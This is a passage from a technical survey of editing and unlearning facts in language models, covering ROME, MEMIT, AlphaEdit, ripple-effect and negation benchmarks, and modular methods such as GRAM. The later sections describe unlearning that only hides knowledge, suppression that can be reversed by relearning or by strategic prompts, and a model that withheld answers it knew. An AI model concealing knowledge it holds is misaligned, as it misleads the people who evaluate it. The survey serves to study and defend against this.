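In the two-fact example, with Ceccaldi's as the only preserved key, $P$ turns Merkel's key $(1, 0)$ into $(0.64, -0.48)$, which is 0.64 times $(1, -0.75)$. AlphaEdit therefore changes the matrix along the same direction as ROME did when $C$ included both keys. The methods differ when there are too many keys to avoid them all. ROME and MEMIT then spread the disturbance, whereas AlphaEdit prevents it along the commonly used directions and does not limit it along the others.

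The table gives the scores after large batches or long sequences of edits, in per cent.

| Model and edits | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits in sequence | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
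| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit is a large improvement over MEMIT on Llama 3, but MEMIT doesn't always fail so badly. In the same test on GPT-J, it still had an efficacy of 98.6 and a paraphrase score of 95.5. AlphaEdit's neighbourhood score on Llama 3 fell by more than 20 points, despite a proof that preserved facts stay the same. The proof covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, and is exact only if the remaining directions have eigenvalues of zero.

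### What the sample leaves out

All three methods account for the rest of the model's knowledge only through a summary of sampled keys, which can worsen the edit's side effects on any key missing from the sample. Suppose a third person has the key $(0.6, -0.8)$, and the editor computed $C$ from Merkel's and Ceccaldi's keys alone. Using $C$ turns the edit away from Ceccaldi's key and towards the third person's. The dot product of the third person's key with $(1, -0.75)$ is 1.2, so that person receives 1.2 times Merkel's correction, twice as much as if the editor had ignored $C$.

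Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, found this effect on a large scale. Wikipedia contains little mathematics or program code, so a summary based on it does not protect the directions those skills depend on. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits with the usual Wikipedia sample, Qwen3-8B solved only 10.9 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When Kwon and colleagues instead based the summary on passages that the model had generated, each starting from a random token, the model solved 79.9 per cent.

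They also tested OLMo 2, whose training data are public. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, it scored 35.2 per cent on the same questions with the Wikipedia sample and 48.5 per cent with a sample of its own training data. Neighbourhood scores would not reveal this sort of damage, because neighbourhood prompts test the same kinds of fact that the edits change.

### Comparing traces with edits

ROME's success seemed to confirm causal tracing. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to the middle of the site that the trace had found. When they instead fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, in the late site, the model gave the new answer to the original prompt but not to reworded ones.

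This evidence compares averages, and the averages of two quantities can peak in the same place even if the quantities are unrelated across individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The traces often peaked outside the range that MEMIT edits (layers 4 to 9 in their numbering, which starts at one). Some peaked in the first three layers and others in layers 16 to 20.

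They then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}[o^*] - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}{1 - P_{\text{before}}[o^*]}$$

A score of 1 means that the new object's probability rose as far as it could. If tracing finds the place to edit, the score should be higher at layers where the fact's trace is strong. The correlation between score and trace strength was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

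Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of which layer to edit alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the rewrite score. The strength of the trace alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

The 94.7 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because most of the explained variance probably comes from the model's last layer. An edit there could hardly have worked, since it changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token and no later attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt. At every other layer tested, ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent, which left almost no variation for a trace to predict.

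The paraphrase score is a fairer test because the layer accounted for 27.9 per cent of its variance, leaving more for tracing to explain. Tracing added 2.4 points. Hase and colleagues also analysed the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, for which tracing should be most useful. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points to the variance explained in the rewrite score. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of questions, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. The main conclusion therefore holds despite the problem with the last layer.

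### Edits that resemble tracing

One possible explanation is that inserting a false fact is too different a task from tracing a true one. Hase and colleagues tested this with four other kinds of edit, some designed to resemble tracing more closely. In their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is Spain and the false one is Sweden. They made each kind of edit with ROME, with MEMIT on five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five.

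| Kind of edit | Goal | Variance explained by layer, ROME (%) | Most that tracing added, any method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more probable | 94.7 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer the model gives when noise hides the name more probable | 29.4 | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 85.7 | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0 | 1.1 |
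| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the name | 42.2 | 3.2 |

Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it is the closest match to causal tracing, because both start from a noisy subject and try to restore the right answer. It was also the only kind of edit for which tracing helped noticeably, and only with fine-tuning. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from each fact's trace. The result for Fact Erasure is perhaps more surprising, because knowing where a fact is should matter most when removing it.

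The experiments used short prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Hase and colleagues caution that larger models or other methods might behave differently. They also don't dismiss tracing, because on average it had pointed to the right token and to MLP layers rather than attention. But it failed to identify which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Why edits work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing finds where activations carry information about the answer, whereas editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will best alter it. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers have contributed, so many layers could store a given fact even if only some of them do.

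Overriding is plausible because of how ROME finds its value. It uses gradient descent through all the layers above the edit to find a vector that makes them output "Swedish", regardless of what the edited layer contributed before. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer's output can control the answer, but it is poor evidence that the layer held the old fact.

Hase and colleagues raise an objection to their own idea: it should matter where information enters the residual stream, because later layers depend on receiving the right input. They cite a 2021 study of BERT as evidence that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study for nearly the opposite claim, that changing the order of layers makes little difference. They used it to support their proposal that any middle layer could store any fact. Both could be partly right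 if neighbouring layers are more interchangeable than distant ones.

Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on their minimal computation paths. If several layers have to transform a name in turn before the model can answer, an edit to any of them could succeed, whether or not the fact is stored there. They didn't test this by editing. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for how Hase and colleagues could still rewrite facts in GPT-J at layer 25, since the primary paths tended to end early.

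The two explanations may conflict less than they seem to. Hochman and colleagues' replacement test showed that the answer still depends on the name's vector after the path has ended, so a late edit could change the answer even though the model needs no further processing there. A direct test would edit the same fact at layers on its path and at layers the path skips, then compare how well the edits generalise.

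### Choosing layers in later work

These methods are still usually called "locate-then-edit", and Fang and colleagues describe causal tracing as the standard first step. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses MEMIT to represent the approach and adopts its assumption that training left the old weights at a least-squares optimum. Work that starts from MEMIT in this way can inherit a range of layers to edit that was originally chosen from an average causal trace.

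Park and Jo cited Hase and colleagues' result and chose which layers to edit by experiment. They used an adapted version of MEMIT to write 500 facts at a time into the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, varying the token position and the range of layers. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, remained strong at its first token and were much weaker at later positions. They succeeded across a broad range of layers but worked best in the early-to-middle ones, which only partly matched the layers identified by tracing.

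## What edited models do with the new fact

The standard scores for an edit show whether a model ranks the new answer above the old one when asked directly, but not whether the edit changed the model's knowledge or only its output after a particular name. A model that had learned that Merkel's mother tongue is Swedish should use that fact to answer other questions and stop naming Swedish as a language she did *not* grow up with. Edited models do much worse on tests of this kind than on the standard ones.

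### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually changes others. If Merkel's mother tongue were Swedish, the mother tongue of Gerhard Schröder's successor as chancellor would also be Swedish. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), call these consequences ripple effects and introduce a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. They report 5,000 edits, but the three subsets they describe total 4,000: 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false statements about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

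The table illustrates the six kinds of question with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are percentages for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the popular subjects. They cover only successful edits, and only questions that relied on facts the model could already produce correctly.

| Test | What should hold after the edit | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
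|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 100 |
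| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 20.6 | 78.0 |

The last column shows results for a simple baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This baseline beat ROME in five of the six comparisons Cohen and colleagues made between the two methods.

ROME's relation specificity score is perhaps the most worrying, because those answers should not have changed. The model lost about four in five of the unrelated facts it had previously recalled about the same subjects. One likely reason is that ROME's key represents only the subject, so the inserted value affects answers to every question about that subject. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, they found that the model had kept its old answer in only 20.5 per cent of them. More often it gave a wrong or irrelevant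 answer, or something like "unknown".

A later comparison supports the ranking but gives lower scores. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) used the same subjects for every method and scored the text each model generated. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 39.6 per cent on GPT-J and 43.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, higher than every weight-editing method tested.

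### Letting the model write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct a model's wrong answers. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They applied six methods to Llama 2 7B Chat, starting from the original model for each edit. On average, the edited models answered 38.5 per cent of the questions correctly, whereas Yang and colleagues put the success rate in earlier reports at 96.8 per cent.

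Much of the difference comes from a testing procedure called teacher forcing. Normally, a model adds each token it generates to its input before generating the next. Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct answer as input, and the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it.

Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name counted as one token, and the edited model would begin with "Albert". Generating freely, it would probably continue with "Einstein". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first token wrong but is then given "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" easy to predict, and "Wilhelm Conrad" makes "Röntgen" easier still. The usual score is the share of matching tokens, so the model scores two thirds for an answer it would never have given. The test also stops at the length of the right answer, so it misses any mistakes that would have followed.

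Yang and colleagues tested these effects separately on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. With a task instruction in the prompt, ROME scored 93.0 per cent under teacher forcing and 85.1 per cent when the model continued from its own tokens. When another model judged the answers, ROME scored 78.3 per cent with answers cut off at the correct length, but 55.6 per cent when the edited model ended its own answers. Limiting the length therefore raised ROME's score by 22.7 points, compared with 7.9 points for supplying the correct tokens.

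In some of those failures, the edited model recalled the new fact but then repeated the right name over and over or contradicted itself, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The 38.5 per cent average combines very different methods. ROME, MEMIT and a form of fine-tuning each scored between 55 and 61 per cent, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, scored 1.2 per cent.

### A thousand edits in a row

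Single edits avoid the damage that accumulates over many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1 per cent on all three models they tested, and MEMIT's to 0.2 per cent or less. Fine-tuning had the highest success rate, at 23 to 53 per cent, but it badly damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions. GRACE left those answers intact, but only about 2 per cent of its edits succeeded.

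MEMIT worked better when it wrote all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but its success rate was still below 30 per cent. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20, its success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches overwrote those edits. Newer methods can fail in the same way. *BetaEdit* (2026) lists several recent editors that score zero on every CounterFact measure after 5,000 edits.

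Editing can damage a model in ways that don't show up in its accuracy. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) examined how models choose between their own stored facts and a document that contradicts them. After a thousand edits, a model could be just as good at multiple-choice reasoning but much worse at judging when to believe the document, even for unedited facts. Its average reliance on documents didn't reveal the problem because reliance rose in some cases and fell in others, leaving less variation between cases but little change in the average.

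### Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models handle the word "not" correctly. In one example, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After a successful edit, a model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". But it also tends to produce "English" when the prompt ends in "is not".

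They also tried the reverse edit, training the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Combining the two edits with the two prompts gives four cases. "English" is the intended answer when the edit and the prompt both contain "not" or both lack it, and a mistake otherwise.

Liu and colleagues tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets and two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table shows how often, in per cent, Llama gave the edit's target answer after being edited with AlphaEdit.

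| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |

The other methods had much the same problem on CounterFact. After ordinary edits, Llama gave the target answer to 67 to 77 per cent of the negated prompts, depending on the method, and Qwen to 52 to 75 per cent. On Wiki-CounterFact, however, Llama gave the target answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts after ordinary edits. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that every method collapses on every dataset.

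The failure is unsurprising given how these methods work. In this prompt, "not" comes after Darrieux's name, and attention only covers earlier tokens, so the edited layer receives the same key with or without "not". The search for the new value favors any vector that makes "English" likely after the training prompt, with no penalty for also making it likely after the opposite prompt.

However, Liu and colleagues do not report how the unedited models completed the negated prompts. An unedited model can also repeat its usual answer after "not", and *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) includes a separate check for this mistake. If unedited Llama often says that Darrieux's mother tongue is not "French", the edit may have changed the fact and left an existing weakness in place. The figures therefore show that edited models handle negation badly, but not how much editing contributes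 to the problem. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to write negated statements into models, but this did not resolve their problems with negation.

### True or false

In Liu and colleagues' other test, which avoids negation, the edited model has to label statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. After AlphaEdit on CounterFact, Llama produced the new answer 95.6 per cent of the time but labelled only 76.5 per cent of the new statements true. For Qwen, the quantities were 86.0 and 31.2 per cent. On MQuAKE, Llama labelled only 33.5 per cent true.

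The scoring makes these results look slightly worse than they are. It leaves out statements that a model labeled true both before and after the edit, but seems to count those whose label changed from true to false as failures. This is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

An edited model can often produce an answer that it rejects when asked to judge it. Davidson and colleagues saw the reverse in ordinary training, where models learned to recognise a new fact before they could produce it. An edited model can even state the new fact and reject it in a single reply. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) tests for replies in which a model states the new fact, denies it and never returns to it, a pattern it calls "epistemic dissonance".

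### When the old answer returns

An edit can also fail when the prompt mentions the old answer, a problem that Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" correctly, but it went back to "Joe Biden" when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of the same prompt.

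Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of opening text: a question, the old answer repeated, and a Wikipedia summary of the old answer. AlphaEdit had a perfect efficacy score without these additions, but the old answer returned in 34.5 per cent of cases after a question, 68.2 per cent after repetition and 72.5 per cent after a Wikipedia summary. However, they selected test cases that fitted their definition of superficial editing, so these figures do not show how often ordinary edits fail this way.

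To find out how the old answer returns, they patched activations from a run with the added text into a run without it, and used the logit lens to follow both answers through the layers. In the earlier layers, the added text weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer still ranked below it. Attention heads in later layers then moved the old answer to the end of the prompt.

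This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that some attention heads store subject-answer pairs in their own weights, which an edit to an MLP layer doesn't change. But the added text also contains the old answer, so some of the heads may be copying it from there.

### Shattered representations

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied why edits damage other knowledge by training a two-layer transformer on random walks through a small artificial world. The world has 2,048 entities, arranged in three different rings. Each ring has eight relations, which link an entity to those one to four steps away in either direction. After training, the model's activations also formed rings, and it recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts. It could also answer most questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen.

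They then used ROME to change single facts. The new answer was between one and four steps around the ring from the old one. Moving it one step lowered the recall of facts that ROME was meant to preserve by about 2 percentage points, but moving it two steps lowered it by 67 points, and four steps by 75. To measure the distortion inside the model, they compared the distances between the entities' vectors before and after the edit:

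$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert_F}$$

Each $D$ is a table of the distances between every pair of entities, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. If every distance doubled, $R$ would be 1. The average distortion was about 12 times as large for a two-step edit as for a one-step edit. In the worst cases the ring disappeared, an effect Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering.

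A false edit contradicts the other facts about the ring, so some disruption is reasonable. But edits that corrected facts the model had learned wrongly also did large damage, lowering recall by about 22 points on average, even though they made the model's knowledge more consistent. Across these corrections, distortion accounted for 90.5 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy. This is strong evidence that distortion and lost accuracy are correlated, but weaker evidence that distortion causes the loss, since a more disruptive weight change could produce both.

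Nishi and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B than in the two-layer model, which may be unusually fragile. They used MEMIT to write 36 false statements about the order of the months into the model, such as "August comes eight months after January." The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the model's ring of months broke up and the more its score on a general reasoning test fell.

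### Newer methods and newer tests

Some developers of editing methods argue that these failures come from poor tuning. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* reports that after MEMIT edits, models preferred the new answer to the correct one on 70 to 75 per cent of questions about a different property of the same subject. It attributes part of the problem to the step size used in the search for the new value, which most later methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. Reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 worked better than MEMIT-LTI, a method that adds three sets of constraints to prevent this error.

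Others have changed what an edit must preserve. AlphaEdit tries to keep a layer's outputs the same for a sample of ordinary inputs. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) instead allow any weight change that hardly affects the model's prediction loss on ordinary text. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and, following Yang and colleagues, had another model judge the edited model's freely written answers.

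| Method | Success with task instruction (%) | Success without it (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 1.2 | 0.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 76.5 |

CrispEdit's main advantage is that it preserves the model's other abilities. Without the instruction, its edits still fail more than half the time, and AlphaEdit does better.

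Other methods are meant to help models reason with the new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) presents new facts within stories, and *EtCon* (2025) adds a consolidation stage after the edit. A simpler idea is to repeat a rank-one edit in several layers, but *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found clear damage to the model's language by the time the edit covered six layers.

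Newer models may need less help to use an edited fact. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* applied ROME to Qwen3.5-9B and asked it questions that required two facts, in an ordinary chat format. The edited model scored 65.8 out of 100 for using the new fact correctly, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. Of the edited model's answers, 57 per cent got full marks and 24 per cent got zero. In 81 per cent of the correct answers, the model stated the edited fact before using it. Stating the fact puts it in the model's context, much as the prompt did in the baseline that scored best on RippleEdits.

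This is good progress on one kind of ripple effect, but the same edited model still preferred the new answer on 67 per cent of questions about other properties of the subject. Other developers have adopted harder tests. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses RippleEdits, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) checks whether edits survive prompts that cast doubt on the new answer. There is still no good evidence that any weight-editing method reliably handles the full range of ripple effects, and retrieval still ranked first in the 2026 comparison on RippleEdits.

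There is even less evidence on negation. The main experiments with CrispEdit and with Qwen3.5 did not include negated questions, so they do not show whether newer methods or models would avoid the Darrieux mistake.

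## Whether deleted facts are gone

Developers sometimes want to remove information from a model rather than replace it. The information might be a person's private details, the contents of a copyrighted book or knowledge that could help an attacker. Researchers call this unlearning. Most unlearning methods train a finished model further until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but the model may still contain the information behind them.

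### Erased, inaccessible or suppressed

Suppose that after unlearning, a model no longer outputs "German" when prompted for Angela Merkel's mother tongue. The fact may be erased, so that the weights favour "German" no more than those of a model that never learned the fact. It may be inaccessible, meaning the weights still hold it but the prompt no longer triggers the computation that retrieves it. Or the model may still retrieve "German" but suppress it before the output.

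Even unedited models often contain information that some prompts fail to retrieve. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, could continue word for word from the first 50 tokens. When they shortened the opening enough, the model produced different text. Supplying the next token of the original made it resume the memorised passage.

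In November 2025, Anthropic described a case of suppression. A model answered all 129 questions in a multiple-choice set correctly, but got only 48.1 per cent right when the prompt hinted that the user meant harm. Intervening on its activations restored most of the correct answers. A hint in a prompt can't change the weights, so the model must have had the knowledge throughout.

### Three measurements

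The probability of the right answer is the easiest quantity to measure. A low probability is consistent with all three explanations, but the answer's rank can be informative. If the probability of "German" has fallen from 60 per cent to 0.1 per cent but remains higher than that of any other language, something in the model still favours "German".

Decoding the activations with a probe or a lens can reveal suppression, since a suppressed answer such as "German" should appear in the middle layers and fade towards the output. Decoding is less useful for telling erased facts from inaccessible ones, because a fact that the prompt didn't retrieve may also leave nothing in the activations to decode.

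Relearning can show whether a fact has been deleted or only hidden. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test that trains the model on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asks about others that cannot be inferred from them. For example, nobody could work out where Merkel was born from the fact that Jean Marais spoke French, so if training on such facts lets the model give her birthplace again, the weights must have held it already. 新智元 reports that in Deeb and Roger's experiments, accuracy on the untrained facts returned to as much as 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

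A simpler version trains the model on text about the removed topic and measures how quickly its performance returns. The training text itself supplies information about the topic, so the result means little without a comparison.

| | Probability of the answer | Decoding from activations | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Same as in a model that never learned the fact | Same as in such a model | As slow as in such a model |
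| Inaccessible | Low for some prompts, perhaps high for others | May fail on prompts that don't retrieve the fact | Usually fast |
| Suppressed | Low, but may still rank above wrong answers | Often succeeds before the last layers | Usually fast |

A model that never learned the fact could still guess "German" from Merkel's surname, so an unlearned model that makes the same guess has not failed the test.

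### Twenty facts written in sequence

Models also forget facts by accident, because later training overwrites earlier training. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied this by writing 20 invented facts into Qwen3-4B one at a time. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a low-rank update and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

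The experiment compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statements gave each fact in two fixed formats, while varied examples expressed it in 24 ways, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences. The test questions were new to the model. Strict scoring required the exact conclusion the question asked for. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen had to say that the vessel would melt. Lenient scoring also accepted an answer that only restated the fact.

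After training on the twentieth fact, models that had seen repeated statements correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 facts under strict scoring, compared with 46 per cent for models that had seen varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the results were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent, respectively.

How the model had learned the earlier fact made little difference to how well it retained it. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact and then ten more, choosing the training data for each stage independently. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model retained 9.0 per cent accuracy on the original fact if it had learned it from repetition and 7.8 per cent if it had learned it from varied examples. When the later facts came as varied examples, it retained 47.8 and 44.2 per cent respectively.

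To see whether the forgotten facts had left a trace, they followed the log-probability of one standard sentence for each fact:

$$r = \frac{\log P_{\text{now}} - \log P_{\text{before}}}{\log P_{\text{written}} - \log P_{\text{before}}}$$

$P_{\text{before}}$ is the sentence's probability in the original model, and $P_{\text{written}}$ is its probability just after the model learned the fact. An $r$ of 1 means that the whole gain remains, and 0 means that none does. Across three training runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, and the median $r$ in those cases was 0.69. With varied training examples, the model failed every question about only three facts, too few for a useful comparison.

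Keeping 69 per cent of a gain in log-probability does not mean keeping 69 per cent of the knowledge. Suppose learning a fact raises the natural logarithm of the sentence's probability by 10. If 6.9 of that remains, the sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as before training, but about 22 times less probable than just after it. Some of the gain could come from learning the spelling of "Zorvathine" or the style of the sentence. Comparing the true sentence with false versions, such as one in which the metal melts when heated, would help to isolate the gain from learning the fact.

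Of the 327 wrong answers in the failed cases, 225 contained something from a fact the model had learned later. A linear memory can fail in a similar way when crosstalk from other facts outscores an answer that is still stored.

O'Neill and colleagues interpret the forgetting as lost access to the facts, but acknowledge that they did not show the facts could be recovered. Training on repeated statements also changed the weights more than training on varied examples, and the models got worse at general knowledge and school mathematics, so part of the forgetting may be due to broader damage. The log-probabilities are good evidence that later training left some trace of the earlier facts, but weaker evidence that those facts were still usable.

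### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Models deliberately trained to forget facts often retain more than a trace of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. On the standard check, a multiple-choice exam, some of these models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

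According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first by probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap compared the models' neurons before and after unlearning to see how each family of methods lowered the scores. One family disrupts the model's computation when the input resembles the forbidden topic, much as a hidden trigger would. Another lets the model compute the answer, then suppresses it shortly before the output. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam tended to be in the first family. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

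The count of 14 is only a rough measure of how much knowledge survived. Ranking the right answer above a few alternatives is easier than producing it, and a model that had never been trained on the topic would get some of the rankings right by elimination. The other nine models may also still contain the knowledge, but in a form that is harder to detect.

Microsoft researchers reached a similar conclusion in a controlled study. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report that a model appeared to have forgotten the chosen information on standard tests, but not when they changed the questions or used strategic prompts.

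Removing a fact after training is predictably difficult, since a single fact usually depends on many neurons, which also serve other facts. Hiding an answer requires much less change than finding and removing every contribution to it.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach is to decide before training where the knowledge will go. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for a topic they planned to remove. When the model trained on text labelled with that topic, they set the gradients for all other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights could learn from it. On some of the remaining text they switched the reserved weights off, which taught the rest of the model to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

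They tried this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text each version had to train on before it could predict such text as well as a normally trained model. After the reserved weights were removed, the model needed 92 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million if the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that distorts a finished model's activations on the unwanted topic, needed only 13 million.

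This comparison is much better evidence of removal than a low exam score, because it includes models that never saw the articles. Training on general knowledge was only about 6 per cent slower.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each MLP layer for each topic. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Its operators could switch each one on or off, so one training run produced 16 versions of the model.

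Their main measure, the compute ratio, is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to match the tested model's prediction loss on a topic. In an early test on children's stories, a model with the module for one topic removed had a ratio of 0.61 on that topic. A model that had never seen those stories scored 0.65, so 0.61 does not indicate poor removal. Both ratios were high because predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires ordinary English, which both models had learned elsewhere.

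GRAM's results on the specialist topics also stayed close to those of data filtering, in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When the models were trained further on about half a million tokens from a removed topic, GRAM limited recovery of that topic about as well as filtering did. The same training mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied to a finished model.

Confining knowledge to a module also helps when some labels are missing. With labels on only half the training data, GRAM's ratio on removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Unlabelled virology text passes through a filter and trains the whole model, whereas in GRAM a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb much of the knowledge in that text.

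The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter model, specialist text still updated the shared weights half the time, because blocking those updates entirely can harm capabilities that developers want to keep. Roland and colleagues measured prediction loss rather than performance on real tasks, and they don't know whether later training as a chatbot would weaken the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

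### Removing one article from Wikipedia

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) deals with whole topics rather than single facts. It gives each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own set of neurons. Every MLP layer in the model has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determines a random selection of 100 sinks, and these are the only sinks active while the model trains on that article.

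Facts found in only one article tend to end up in that article's sinks without anyone labelling them. Every article updates the shared neurons, so what they learn from one article keeps being disturbed by updates from others. Each sink is active for only one article in 80, so it suffers much less interference. Once the sinks predict a fact well, little error remains to train the shared neurons on it. The shared neurons still learn facts that recur across many articles.

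To measure recall, Ghosal and colleagues used a truth ratio, which compares the right answer $\hat a$ to a question $q$ with a set $A$ of plausible wrong ones:

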